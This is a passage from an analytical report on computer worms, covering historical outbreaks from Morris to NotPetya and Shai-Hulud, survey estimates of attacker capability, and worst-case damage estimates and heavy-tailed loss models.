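| Morris | none known | too many copies ignored the check for other copies, so machines overloaded |
| Code Red | the first version kept trying the same addresses, and the White House could easily avoid the planned attack | none known |
| Slammer | it used a port that networks could block at little cost | none known |
| Conficker | it spread so widely that its authors attracted unwanted attention | defenders missed two or three domains, which let the authors update more machines |
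| Witty | its random-number generator missed some addresses | none known |
| WannaCry | a stranger could trigger the kill switch | the attackers couldn't tell who had paid, so paying was little use |
| NotPetya | a power cut saved a vital Maersk server | it spread abroad from the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies |

The Maersk server was a domain controller, which stores the accounts and permissions that staff need to use a company's network. NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data, but a backup domain controller in Ghana survived because of a local blackout shortly before the attack. Halstead and Righetti take this from Greenberg's book *Sandworm*. Without the backup in Ghana, Maersk would probably have needed much longer than ten days to recover.

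The Morris worm's extra copies, WannaCry's kill switch and NotPetya's spread abroad (if that was an accident) each changed the whole outcome.

The table has more accidents that reduced damage than increased it, but this doesn't show which kind is more common. Worms with serious bugs in their copying code rarely become famous, so the table leaves out many lucky escapes. It also leaves out failures that weren't due to luck, such as worms blocked by a good firewall.

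### What would stop someone who wanted the most damage

Halstead and Righetti surveyed four cybersecurity experts and 13 people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. For each type of attacker, they asked how likely it was that, within a year, at least one would be willing to release a data-damaging worm if able to. They also asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen attacker of that type could write an elite exploit with a year's work. Each cell gives Halstead and Righetti's own median estimate, then the experts', then the forecasters'.

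| Type of attacker | At least one willing | Able to write an elite exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Individual professional | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% |
| Team of ten | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% |
| State with a team of 100 | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% |
| State with a team of 1,000 | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% |

On these estimates, the attackers most willing to release a destructive worm are the least able to write a strong exploit for it. This is partly because there may be a million hobbyists and only about five states in the last row, so it is much more likely that at least one hobbyist is willing. The groups also disagree widely about criminal teams, and four experts are too few to settle the question.

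The near-zero figures for individuals may also be too reassuring. To keep their model simple, Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a category has the same ability, so 0.1% is the chance that all individual professionals can write an elite exploit. But abilities vary, and Orange Tsai shows that a very talented individual can write one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, so if one in a thousand could do it, that would be 10 to 100 people.

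The threat of prosecution or harm to their own country would not stop someone who wanted to do as much damage as possible and didn't care about the consequences. Such an attacker would also have no reason to save the exploit for something else. They would therefore lack most of the reasons for restraint that kept criminals and states from doing worse. They would still be likely to make mistakes, particularly if they worked alone, but a patient attacker can test a worm before releasing it.

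The scarcity of exploits would stop most such people, but that scarcity could end suddenly, as it did in 2017. A rich attacker might also be able to buy an exploit, although brokers sell mainly to governments.

Patching would not help at first against an attacker with a zero-day. Firewalls, barriers between parts of a network and software that detects unusual behaviour could still slow the worm, but it is hard to know how much without knowing how the worm works. Backups would help only if the worm couldn't reach them. An elite exploit gives an attacker enough control to encrypt backups connected to an infected machine, so the safest copies are those kept offline, as Maersk's surviving copy was by chance.

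## How much damage a worst-case worm could do

NotPetya cost roughly $10 billion, even though its creators aimed it at one country and used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Halstead and Righetti think that a worst-case version of NotPetya or WannaCry could have cost about $100 billion in 2017. Nobody can check this estimate against a real outbreak, so its accuracy depends on its assumptions, mainly about how many machines the worm infects and how much each infection costs.

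### Faster than people can respond

The early worst-case studies were about how fast a worm could spread. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues simulated worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that tried ten addresses a second, about as many as Code Red, took several hours to infect nearly all of them. At 100 addresses a second, it took less than an hour. The fastest worm they simulated also started with a list of 10,000 likely targets, and its copies avoided trying the same addresses. It finished in about 15 minutes, so they called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about 15 minutes of fame.

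They also described a "flash worm", whose author would list nearly all the vulnerable machines before releasing it. A rough calculation suggested that it could infect them in less than 30 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated such a worm, which on average infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. The paper estimated that reaching 95% would take 1.3 seconds if the worm attacked services that require a connection before accepting data, such as web servers.

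The simulation drew on real data, including 182 million measurements of how long messages took to cross the Internet and the speeds at which machines infected by Witty had sent packets. But the researchers gave the attacker the advantages of an accurate list of targets, a very fast connection for the first copy, and fast machines for the copies that did most of the spreading. Real lists go out of date, and if one address near the start were wrong, every machine that the missing copy was supposed to infect could escape infection.

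At these speeds, people can't reduce the number of infections. Shutting down systems 45 minutes after staff first reported the worm, as the English hospital did with WannaCry, would be far too late, and so would blocking it within an hour, as networks did with Slammer. Automatic defences would have trouble too. Staniford and colleagues point out that a defence has to combine information from several sites to recognise a flash worm, and by then the worm has finished spreading. They suggest delaying some traffic in case it is part of an attack. A flash worm at top speed would be easier for some automatic systems to detect, so its author might slow it down.

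A slow worm could also escape notice. In their 2002 paper, Staniford and colleagues argued that a worm could infect more than ten million machines by spreading only when computers contacted each other anyway, for example to share files. It would produce no burst of scanning.

Speed by itself does little harm. Slammer was already too fast for people to stop, and most of the sites it hit recovered within hours. A faster worm is much more dangerous if it also destroys data, because stopping the traffic doesn't undo the damage.

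### Fifty million computers

Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson put a price on a fast, destructive worm in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004). They assumed that it would attack Windows and infect 50 million computers. According to a post on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, their total was $52 billion to $103 billion. The calculation adds up the four kinds of loss they counted:

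loss = machines infected × (lost work + repair + lost data + damage to the machine)

Redmond Channel Partner reports that the published totals all assume 50 million infections, so their range reflects only uncertainty about the cost per machine, which works out to about $1,040 to $2,060. At the same cost per machine, a worm that infected ten million computers would cause $10 billion to $21 billion in damage.

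Weaver and Paxson defended their figure of 50 million infected computers by pointing to Blaster, which infected at least eight million even though a patch existed. A worm that used an unpatched flaw could presumably infect many more, but six times as many is a guess. ILOVEYOU may be a precedent. Halstead and Righetti cite a claim that it infected 50 million computers in ten days, but that count comes from the press, and ILOVEYOU needed people to open an attachment.

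Bradner (2004) wrote in *Estimating the cost of a Windows Armageddon*, published in the trade magazine Network World, that one attack could within a few hours cost US businesses more than Guatemala's GDP. That loss would have been about 0.4% to 0.8% of annual US output.

Stuart Staniford, originally the third author, took his name off the paper because he thought its damage estimate was too low. The NANOG poster suspected it was too high. He wrote that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year, so companies might have already budgeted for much of this cost.

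The budget argument partly holds for repair costs. But a company that plans a rebuild can save its data first and do a few machines at a time, which it can't do if a worm wipes them all on the same morning. Maersk's losses from NotPetya later gave Staniford's view some support, at about $4,000 to $6,000 for each computer it had to reinstall. Weaver and Paxson's average, though, also had to cover small offices and other places where losing a computer costs much less, so $1,000 to $2,000 may not be far off.

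### The Bashe scenarios

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) describes a hypothetical worldwide ransomware outbreak and estimates its cost to companies. CyRiM was a Singapore-based research project on insurance for cyberattacks, and Lloyd's was one of its founding members. Researchers at the University of Cambridge wrote the scenario.

In the story, a criminal gang hires six programmers and avoids WannaCry's mistakes. The worm has no kill switch, exploits a flaw that has no patch, and identifies which victims have paid. It arrives just before New Year in an email about a year-end bonus. Once one employee opens the attachment, the worm spreads through the company's network, encrypts the data and emails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. Within 24 hours it has encrypted nearly 30 million machines.

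The researchers estimated the cost of three versions of this attack. Halstead and Righetti inferred the last two machine counts in the table from the number of infected companies.

| | Mildest | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running a targeted system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Machines encrypted | 30 million | about 60 million | about 73 million |
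| Backups deleted | no | no | yes |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |
| Total loss per machine | $2,800 | $2,600 | $2,600 |

The versions are easy to mix up. In *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, Lloyd's puts the $193 billion loss from the most severe version next to the 30 million machines from the mildest. Dividing that loss by that number of machines gives about $6,400 per machine, more than twice the real figure.

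Of the $59 billion direct loss in the mildest version, $50 billion is lost production and consumption, $8 billion is clean-up and about $1 billion is ransoms. CyRiM assumed that cleaning each machine would cost $350, or $10.5 billion for 30 million machines, so the published figures are not quite consistent. The estimate of lost business affects the total much more, and Halstead and Righetti could not tell what basis CyRiM had for its assumptions about the length and severity of the disruption.

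The total also depends heavily on how vulnerable the researchers thought each industry was. In the mildest version, they expected between 1% and 9% of companies to be infected, with the highest rates in sectors such as retail, banking and education. They say Asia would lose only $6 billion, compared with $46 billion in the United States, because it has relatively few companies in the most vulnerable industries. Asia's share would be 7% of the world's loss, which seems too low for a region that produces more than a third of the world's output.

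Deleting the backups adds surprisingly little to the estimated damage. The average loss per infected company is about $317,000 in the middle version and $315,000 in the most severe one, so the total rises only because the worm infects more companies. CyRiM did include extra claims for lost data in its estimate of insurers' losses. But a company without backups would probably also be closed for longer, so the $193 billion probably understates the cost of a worm that destroyed backups.

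Indirect losses are also modest, at about 45% of direct losses. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that NotPetya cost its victims' customers four times as much as it cost the victims themselves. Applying that ratio to the mildest version would raise its total from $85 billion to $295 billion. The 45% ratio may still be more realistic for a worldwide outbreak, because NotPetya hit unusually important suppliers, such as Maersk and FedEx, while most companies in the Bashe scenarios are much smaller. The NotPetya ratio also depends on the doubtful $7.3 billion figure.

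CyRiM says the most severe version represents the 95th percentile but isn't an upper limit. This seems to mean that an attack of this kind would have about a 5% chance of being worse. The percentile doesn't measure how likely such an attack is.

### WannaCry without a kill switch or a patch

Halstead and Righetti consider what WannaCry might have done without its kill switch, and then without Microsoft's patch as well.

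Halstead and Righetti suggest that WannaCry infections could have been 50 to 200 times higher without the kill switch and with no other changes. They base this partly on Kryptos Logic's figure of 14 to 16 million prevented infections, which counts many machines more than once. The company estimates that the kill switch spared two to three million machines, only 9 to 13 times the 230,000 that WannaCry infected. Infecting those machines too would have added $17 billion to $26 billion in damage, at the cost of about $8,700 per infection that Halstead and Righetti assume.

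They estimate that without a patch, WannaCry could have infected about 400 million computers, which was every computer in active use running Windows 8 or earlier. They start with 230,000 infections after seven hours and assume the number doubles about every 1.2 hours. The table compares their results with those from the logistic equation, in which growth slows as fewer machines are left to infect.

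| Extra hours | Infections, constant doubling | Infections, logistic equation | Loss, constant doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 million | 2.3 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | 22 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | 63 million | $674 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | 148 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 13 | 444 million | 205 million | $3.9 trillion |

Constant doubling and the logistic equation give nearly the same number of infections for the first eight hours. After 13 hours, constant doubling gives more infections than there are vulnerable machines, while the logistic equation gives infections on about half of those machines. By the logistic equation, the worm would need almost four more hours to infect 90% of them.

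The timing is uncertain. If the worm had started on one machine and doubled steadily to reach 230,000 in seven hours, its doubling time would have been about 24 minutes instead of 1.2 hours. At that rate it would have infected half of the 400 million in a little over four more hours.

Neither calculation accounts for people switching off or disconnecting their computers. The kill switch took effect at around four on a Friday afternoon in Britain, so another 13 hours would have run until about five on Saturday morning. Many office computers in Europe would have been off by then, and news of the worm had already spread. The attackers could have partly avoided this by making the worm wait before encrypting anything.

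### Why losses grow more slowly than infections

The last column of the table assumes that the ten-millionth infection costs as much as the first. Halstead and Righetti give two reasons to doubt this. A company may have to close once the worm has infected a tenth of its computers, so infecting the rest adds much less damage. Cleaning up also gets cheaper per machine, because a method that works on one computer will work on others.

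Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and loses $1 million each day it is closed. If the worm infects 100 of them, and the company closes for five days and spends $350 cleaning each infected machine, it loses $5.04 million. If the worm infects all 1,000 and the company still closes for five days, it loses $5.35 million, only 6% more.

But recovery might take longer if the worm infects every machine, especially if other companies need help at the same time. In the Bashe scenarios, companies wait for replacement computers, and technicians can't keep up with requests. A worldwide outbreak also leaves fewer rivals able to take over lost business. The cost per machine could therefore rise again in a very large outbreak, which Halstead and Righetti's adjustment doesn't account for.

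### How they arrive at $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti also make two estimates from NotPetya's effects in Ukraine:

- The finance minister put the loss at up to 0.5% of GDP. The same share of world output in 2017 would be $408 billion.
- An official said that NotPetya had put 5% of the country's computers beyond repair. The same share worldwide would be about 100 million computers. At $500 each, replacing them would cost $50 billion, although Halstead and Righetti give the result as $25 billion, apparently by mistake.

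Halstead and Righetti don't trust the minister's figure, and the second estimate leaves out lost business. The three estimates based on WannaCry and NotPetya therefore range from tens of billions of dollars to trillions, and Halstead and Righetti use judgement to narrow that range. They think losses above $200 billion are less plausible because defenders would respond, and losses above $100 billion are less plausible because damage grows more slowly.

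They then rely mainly on the Bashe scenarios. The mildest, at $85 billion, is the closest to a worst-case WannaCry, although it targets about 43% of devices and WannaCry could infect only about 20% of computers. It implies a cost of $2,800 per machine, much less than their own estimates for the 2017 worms. At that cost, about 36 million infections would cause $100 billion in losses. That is less than a tenth of the machines WannaCry could have reached if the flaw it exploited had not been patched.

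The number of infections is the most doubtful part. The Bashe worm depends on someone opening an email, while WannaCry needed no help from users and might have reached more companies. The CyRiM researchers also assumed that the worm would reach less than 30% of the computers in most infected companies. But Halstead and Righetti cite reports that WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, and that NotPetya infected 90% of a Ukrainian bank's computers and 70% of the Ukrainian post office's.

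Weaver and Paxson's estimate for the United States alone was about the same size, but it only weakly supports the $100 billion figure. The totals are similar because both groups assumed tens of millions of infections and a cost of $1,000 to $3,000 per machine. If a worm infected 200 million machines at $2,800 each, the loss would be $560 billion.

A loss of $100 billion would have been about 0.12% of world output in 2017. If the Ukrainian minister was right, NotPetya cost Ukraine four times that share of its output. In most countries, no single program is as widely used by companies as M.E.Doc was in Ukraine, so other countries are unlikely to all lose the same share. Still, a worldwide loss of several hundred billion dollars is hard to rule out.

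If Halstead and Righetti are right, a worst-case worm in 2017 would have done about ten times as much damage as NotPetya and 25 to 100 times as much as WannaCry. Because defences have improved since then, they use a damage range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today.

### What the estimates leave out

All these estimates leave out some of the worst possible consequences. Weaver and Paxson excluded damage to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. CyRiM counted only private companies, although it said public institutions would probably be infected too.

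The Bashe scenarios include some infected power and telephone companies, 2% to 4% of them in the mildest version, and shops lose sales because payment systems fail. But the researchers calculated indirect losses from data on normal trade between industries, which may miss the effect of several essential services failing together. A shop may spend only 1% of its income on electricity, but it can't open without power, even if the bank's computers are working.

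Each estimate also covers only one outbreak. In 2017 two worms used the same exploit less than seven weeks apart, and in the Bashe scenario companies need up to a year to repair all their machines. A second attack during that year could hit companies that had already used up their cash and spare equipment. But people tend to install patches after a large outbreak, as many did after Code Red returned, so a second worm would do the most additional harm if it used a different flaw.

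None of the totals includes deaths. The CyRiM researchers say that some patients might die from delayed treatment, but they don't estimate how many. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, 10,000 deaths would add $100 billion. WannaCry is weak evidence about whether 10,000 deaths is realistic, because it disrupted English hospitals for only about a week. A worm that also wiped backups could keep hospitals from treating patients normally for weeks.

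## Whether peak damage is rising, and what a short record says about larger outbreaks

Peak damage, the loss from the worst single outbreak in a period, clearly grew between 1988 and the early 2000s. Whether it has grown since then depends mostly on how much one trusts the published losses for a few email worms. A worst-case worm in 2017 might have cost about $100 billion, roughly ten times as much as NotPetya.

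### A shrinking share of machines

The Morris worm infected between 2% and 10% of the machines on the Internet. Of the later worms in the table below, only Conficker reached that range, at its low end. Each share is the number of infections divided by a rough number of computers at the time. For 2001 and 2003 that number comes from the Internet Systems Consortium's surveys of Internet addresses. For 2008 it is an estimate by Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers, which Maillart and Sornette cite in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008). For 2017 it is Halstead and Righetti's figure for all the world's computers.

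| Outbreak | Machines infected | Computers at the time | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | 1,000 to 6,000 | 60,000 | 2% to 10% |
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | 126 million | 0.3% |
| Slammer (2003) | 75,000 | 172 million | 0.04% |
| Conficker (2008) | 10 million | 600 million | 1.7% |
| WannaCry (2017) | 230,000 | 2 billion | 0.01% |
| NotPetya (2017) | 670,000 | 2 billion | 0.03% |

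These counts don't all measure the same thing, but the drop from Morris to NotPetya is at least 50-fold, much too large to be explained by differences in measurement. Conficker interrupted the decline, and ILOVEYOU may have exceeded Morris's share. If ILOVEYOU infected 50 million computers, that would be equal to more than half of the 93 million addresses counted in the July 2000 survey. But the survey missed many office computers, and the infection count is doubtful.

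A worm that infects a small share of the world's computers can still infect a large share of one country's. NotPetya may have hit a tenth of the computers in Ukraine, about the same share as the highest estimate for Morris.

### Losses as a share of world output

The trend in losses is less clear. The next table compares losses with World Bank figures for world output in the same year. The losses for the four outbreaks from 2000 to 2008 are the ones Johansmeyer chose for his dataset, and the last column shows the comparison if those four are ten times too high.

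| Outbreak | Published loss | Share of world output | Share with early figures cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | up to $10 million | up to 0.00005% | not cut |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | $15 billion | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| SoBig (2003) | $37 billion | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| MyDoom (2004) | $38 billion | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| Conficker (2008) | $9.1 billion | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| WannaCry (2017) | $1 billion to $4 billion | 0.001% to 0.005% | not cut |
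| NotPetya (2017) | $10 billion | 0.01% | not cut |

On the published figures, peak damage fell by almost 90% between 2003 and 2017. The two peaks would be equal if the early figures were about eight times too high. If they were ten times too high, NotPetya would be slightly above SoBig and MyDoom, and the peak would hardly have changed. Halstead and Righetti wouldn't be surprised by an error of ten times or more, so the data can't show whether peak damage has risen or fallen since 2003. It clearly rose before then, because even a tenth of SoBig's published loss is more than 100 times Morris's highest estimate as a share of output.

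Johansmeyer accepts the published figures and concludes that the Internet has become safer as it has matured. No event since 2009 has reached the average loss in his dataset. Halstead and Righetti distrust the amounts but see no reason why the size of the exaggeration would have changed over time. It may have changed because the sources did. The consulting firm mi2g supplied or influenced many of the figures up to 2004, but not those for 2017.

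If losses stayed level while the share of machines infected fell, each infection must have become more expensive. One would expect this as companies depend more on their computers. But NotPetya also wiped disks, which SoBig and MyDoom didn't, and the 2017 figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

### CrowdStrike, an outage without an attacker

A better test of dependence came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows but about 37 times as many as WannaCry infected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 80 minutes. The update was not malicious and left the data on the machines intact, but staff had to repair many of them by hand.

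Two companies that model cyber risk disagreed about the outage's cost. Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion, while Cyence estimated $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer prefers the lower estimate, partly because the higher one would make the outage costlier than WannaCry. But the estimate of WannaCry's cost is too weak to serve as a check. He also says insurers told him that the total loss was not far above the insured loss, which is better evidence, although outsiders can't verify it.

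Delta Air Lines claimed more than $500 million in a lawsuit against CrowdStrike, according to Security Management's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*. A company suing for damages has a reason to claim a lot. But if the claim is right, one airline's losses equal nearly a third of Cyence's best estimate of $1.7 billion, which suggests that the estimate is too low.

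Those totals work out to between $200 and $640 per machine, compared with about $15,000 for NotPetya. So an outage isn't always very expensive, even where people rely on computers. The cost depends heavily on whether the data survives and whether someone knows how to fix the problem.

The outage also showed how far a trusted supplier's software can reach. NotPetya's creators used a tax program common in one country, while CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. If the same 8.5 million machines had lost their data, at a cost of $2,800 each as in the mildest Bashe scenario, the loss would have been about $24 billion. An attacker who controlled such an update would not need a worm, because the supplier's system would deliver the payload.

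### Attacks on one company with many customers

CrowdStrike was one of four events between May 2023 and July 2024 that Johansmeyer counts as cyber catastrophes, none of which was a worm. The others were the theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and attacks on Change Healthcare, which handles payments for American medical providers, and CDK, which supplies software to car dealers. His dataset has only six events from 2005 to 2022, so four in 16 months is a big increase. But each was small compared with his earlier figures, and he concludes that catastrophes are becoming more frequent, smaller and "completely manageable".

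The claim about frequency is better supported than the claim about size. Johansmeyer puts the total for the four events at $5.7 billion in one place and $8 billion to $10 billion in another. For MOVEit, he replaced a public estimate of more than $9 billion with $1 billion after talking to people in the insurance industry. He had good grounds to reject the higher figure, which assumed a fixed cost for every stolen record. On that assumption, the reinsurer Wilton Re would have lost about $200 million, nearly 80% of its yearly income from life and health premiums, but it had announced no such loss.

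Johansmeyer's figure for Change Healthcare seems too low. His dataset lists $1.6 billion, the top of the range that the company's owner, UnitedHealth, projected in April 2024 for its own costs that year. UnitedHealth later put those costs at about $3.1 billion. Neither amount includes the losses of hospitals and doctors whose payments were delayed.

The dataset also excludes attacks on a single victim, however expensive. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) defends this choice on the grounds that large single losses, such as those of the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, don't necessarily have the wider effects of an event with many direct victims. It adds that insurers use "catastrophe" for any widespread event that significantly affects the market. The United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, and most are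 fairly small.

But an attack on one company can harm thousands of others. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers that had no orders while the factories were shut down. That cost is higher than the lower estimate of WannaCry's worldwide loss. If businesses increasingly depend on a few large companies, damage could rise without showing up in a dataset of widespread attacks.

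### Worms in software packages

Worms returned in a new form in September 2025, when one known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download to avoid writing everything from scratch. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing the developer's packages, it used the key to release infected versions of them.

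CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said this first outbreak had compromised more than 500 packages. A second version followed in November and could delete the files in a developer's home folder if it failed to steal anything. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, later said the theft of about $8.5 million from its users was probably connected to keys exposed in the November outbreak.

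That loss is less than a thousandth of NotPetya's. A count of packages is also hard to compare with a count of machines, because some packages have millions of downloads a week and others almost none. These worms matter more for how they spread. They use stolen keys and the trust that developers place in each other's code, so the scarcity of elite exploits doesn't hold them back. But whoever runs a registry can delete every infected package in one place, while nobody could clean every machine infected with Conficker that way.

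### What a largest loss can show

A future worm could cause a larger loss than any so far. If outbreaks are independent and conditions stay the same, then after 17 major worms, the next is as likely as any of them to be the worst of the 18. It therefore has about a 6% chance of setting a record, whatever the distribution of losses.

How far the next record loss would exceed the last depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes rare, very large losses. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of a large loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. With such a distribution, a few events can account for most of the total loss.

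A common heavy-tailed model is the power law. For losses above some threshold u, the chance that a loss is greater than x is:

P(loss > x) = (u/x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as that loss grows, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If a loss has passed $10 billion, the chance that it passes $100 billion is (10/100)^α, or 10^−α.

| | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
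|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a loss above $10 billion exceeds $100 billion | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it exceeds $1 trillion | 4% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Growth in the typical record when the number of outbreaks doubles | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |

The last row matters for judging trends because, when losses have a heavy tail, the worst loss on record keeps growing as more outbreaks happen, even if worms are not becoming more dangerous.

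When α is 1 or less, the average loss is mathematically infinite. Real losses are finite, but the average of past losses is then a poor guide to future ones, because a single new event can cause more damage than all the earlier ones combined.

### The evidence for heavy tails

The value 0.7 comes from Maillart and Sornette, who studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. They measured each event by the number of people whose data was lost. The largest was an attack on the retailer TJX, which probably exposed more than 90 million records. Above about 70,000 records, the data fitted a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. A more flexible curve with two parameters fitted no better in that range.

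The exponent was about the same for companies, universities, governments and medical institutions. It also stayed the same while the number of events rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off. With α at 0.7, doubling the number of events multiplies the total number of records lost by about 2.7.

This is good evidence about stolen records, but losing ten times as many records doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much. The assumption that it does made the MOVEit estimate so high. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used financial losses from 2008 to 2020 instead. It still found exponents below 1 and concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, whatever the industry or type of risk. Its main point was that such losses may be uninsurable, because no premium based on an average would be safe.

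Other researchers prefer different curves. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites both the 0.7 power law and work that fits the size of data breaches with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. That distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its average is finite, and the probability of exceeding a given size falls by a larger factor with each tenfold increase. The two curves can look alike over the range of the data but give very different probabilities for a loss ten times larger than any seen so far.

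A single exponent may also be wrong for cyber losses as a whole. In *What Are the Actual Costs of Cyber Risk Events?* (2019), Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs modelled extreme losses separately from everyday ones. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz fitted ordinary losses and the tail together, using complaints to the French Gendarmerie. They suggested classifying types of attack by how heavy their tails are.

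All of these studies mainly describe what individual victims lost, while the loss from a worm is a worldwide total over many victims. Applying Maillart and Sornette's fitting method to Johansmeyer's worldwide totals for 24 events, with his threshold of $800 million, gives an α of about 0.5. If the events before 2009 cost only a tenth of what he lists, 16 events stay above the threshold, α rises to about 0.9, and the chance that a loss above $10 billion exceeds $100 billion falls from 32% to 13%.

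His figures also conflict with a simple power law. Ten of the losses are above $10 billion in 2025 dollars, so with α at 0.5, about three of them should have passed $100 billion. None did, which would happen only about 2% of the time under that power law. The tail may get thinner for very large losses, or the figures may be wrong. If the early figures are cut to a tenth, only NotPetya remains above $10 billion, and one event is too few to estimate how often losses that large pass $100 billion.

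### What 38 years without a catastrophe rule out

No worm has threatened civilisation in the 38 years since Morris released his. That is reassuring, but at 95% confidence it only rules out such worms arriving at a rate above about 8% a year. If they arrive at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 38 years is e^(−38r), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/38, or 8%.

Much lower rates would still be alarming. At 2% a year, the chance of 38 years without such a worm is 47%, and at 1% it is 68%, so these rates are hard to distinguish from zero with a record this short. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

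The rate can't have been constant either. In 1988 almost nothing essential depended on the Internet, so those early years are weak evidence about the danger now. Counting only from 2007, when there were already hundreds of millions of computers, leaves 19 years of data and puts the limit on the rate at about 16%.

There are at least some smaller disasters to count. Halstead and Righetti find two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost $1 billion or more, WannaCry and NotPetya, and put the rate at about 13% a year. With only two events in 17 years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1% to more than 40%. That interval assumes the two worms were independent, but both used the same leaked exploit. Counting them as one event lowers the rate to about 6%.

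Civilisation-threatening worms must be rarer than billion-dollar ones, so the 8% limit adds very little to the 13% figure. The power-law exponent, α, matters far more. If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar worm is 13% and losses follow a power law, the yearly chance of a worm causing more than $100 billion in losses is about 0.5% (once in 200 years) if α is 0.7, 0.13% (once in 770 years) if α is 1, and 0.001% (once in 77,000 years) if α is 2.

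In an earlier round of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters to estimate the chance of at least one $10 billion data-damaging worm in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI. The median answers were about 12% for the experts and 5% for the forecasters. The historical record of one such worm in 17 years works out to about 6% a year. The forecasters' median was close to that, while the experts apparently thought the risk was higher than the past rate.

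### Records that only survivors can read

If a worm had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who looks back at the history of worms will find no such event, whether the risk was high or low. Some writers on extinction call this the anthropic shadow and argue that it makes the past look safer than it was. But Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record doesn't mislead people in this way.

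The dispute matters less for worms than for asteroids or nuclear war. A worm that cost $1 trillion would leave plenty of survivors to record it, so survivorship bias can't explain why there is no record of one. If large losses are rarer versions of small ones, we would also expect several outbreaks of that size before one that ended civilisation. But a worm could be worse than its predecessors in a completely different way, such as by disabling electricity grids, and then the smaller outbreaks would give no warning.

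### Limits on how large a loss can get

We can judge the risk of a larger outbreak more confidently from how worms work than from the number of years without one. WannaCry could have infected only about a fifth of the world's computers, however long it ran. Even if a worm ruined all 2 billion computers in the world, replacing them at $500 each would cost $1 trillion, a little over 1% of world output in 2017.

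Lost work has a limit too. The world produced about $224 billion a day in 2017, so a loss of $100 billion is less than half a day's output. A worm that cut world output by a tenth for two weeks would cost about $310 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on the global financial system could cost $3.5 trillion over five years, which is less than 1% of world output over the same period.

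Johansmeyer adds that much of the damage is reversible. He contrasts cyberattacks with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of separate places to repair, some hard to reach until crews had cleared the debris. A worm leaves buildings and roads intact. The contrast is a little overstated, since staff had to repair many of the CrowdStrike machines one at a time, but Maersk did reinstall 49,000 computers in ten days.

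A limit on losses also makes the average finite. With α at 0.7, worms that cause at least $1 billion in damage cost about $8 billion on average if no loss can exceed $150 billion, the upper end of Halstead and Righetti's range for a worm released today. The average doubles to about $16 billion if the limit is $1 trillion. Finding the right limit requires studying what a worm could reach and how quickly people could recover, because it can't be determined from data on past outbreaks.

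Maillart and Sornette found a limit of this kind in their data. An organisation can't lose more records than it holds, so the tail was cut off at a size that depended on the organisation. An organisation with ten times as many employees as another could lose, at most, about 20 times as many records. If something similar is true of worms, the limit rises as more of the economy relies on the same software and the same few suppliers.

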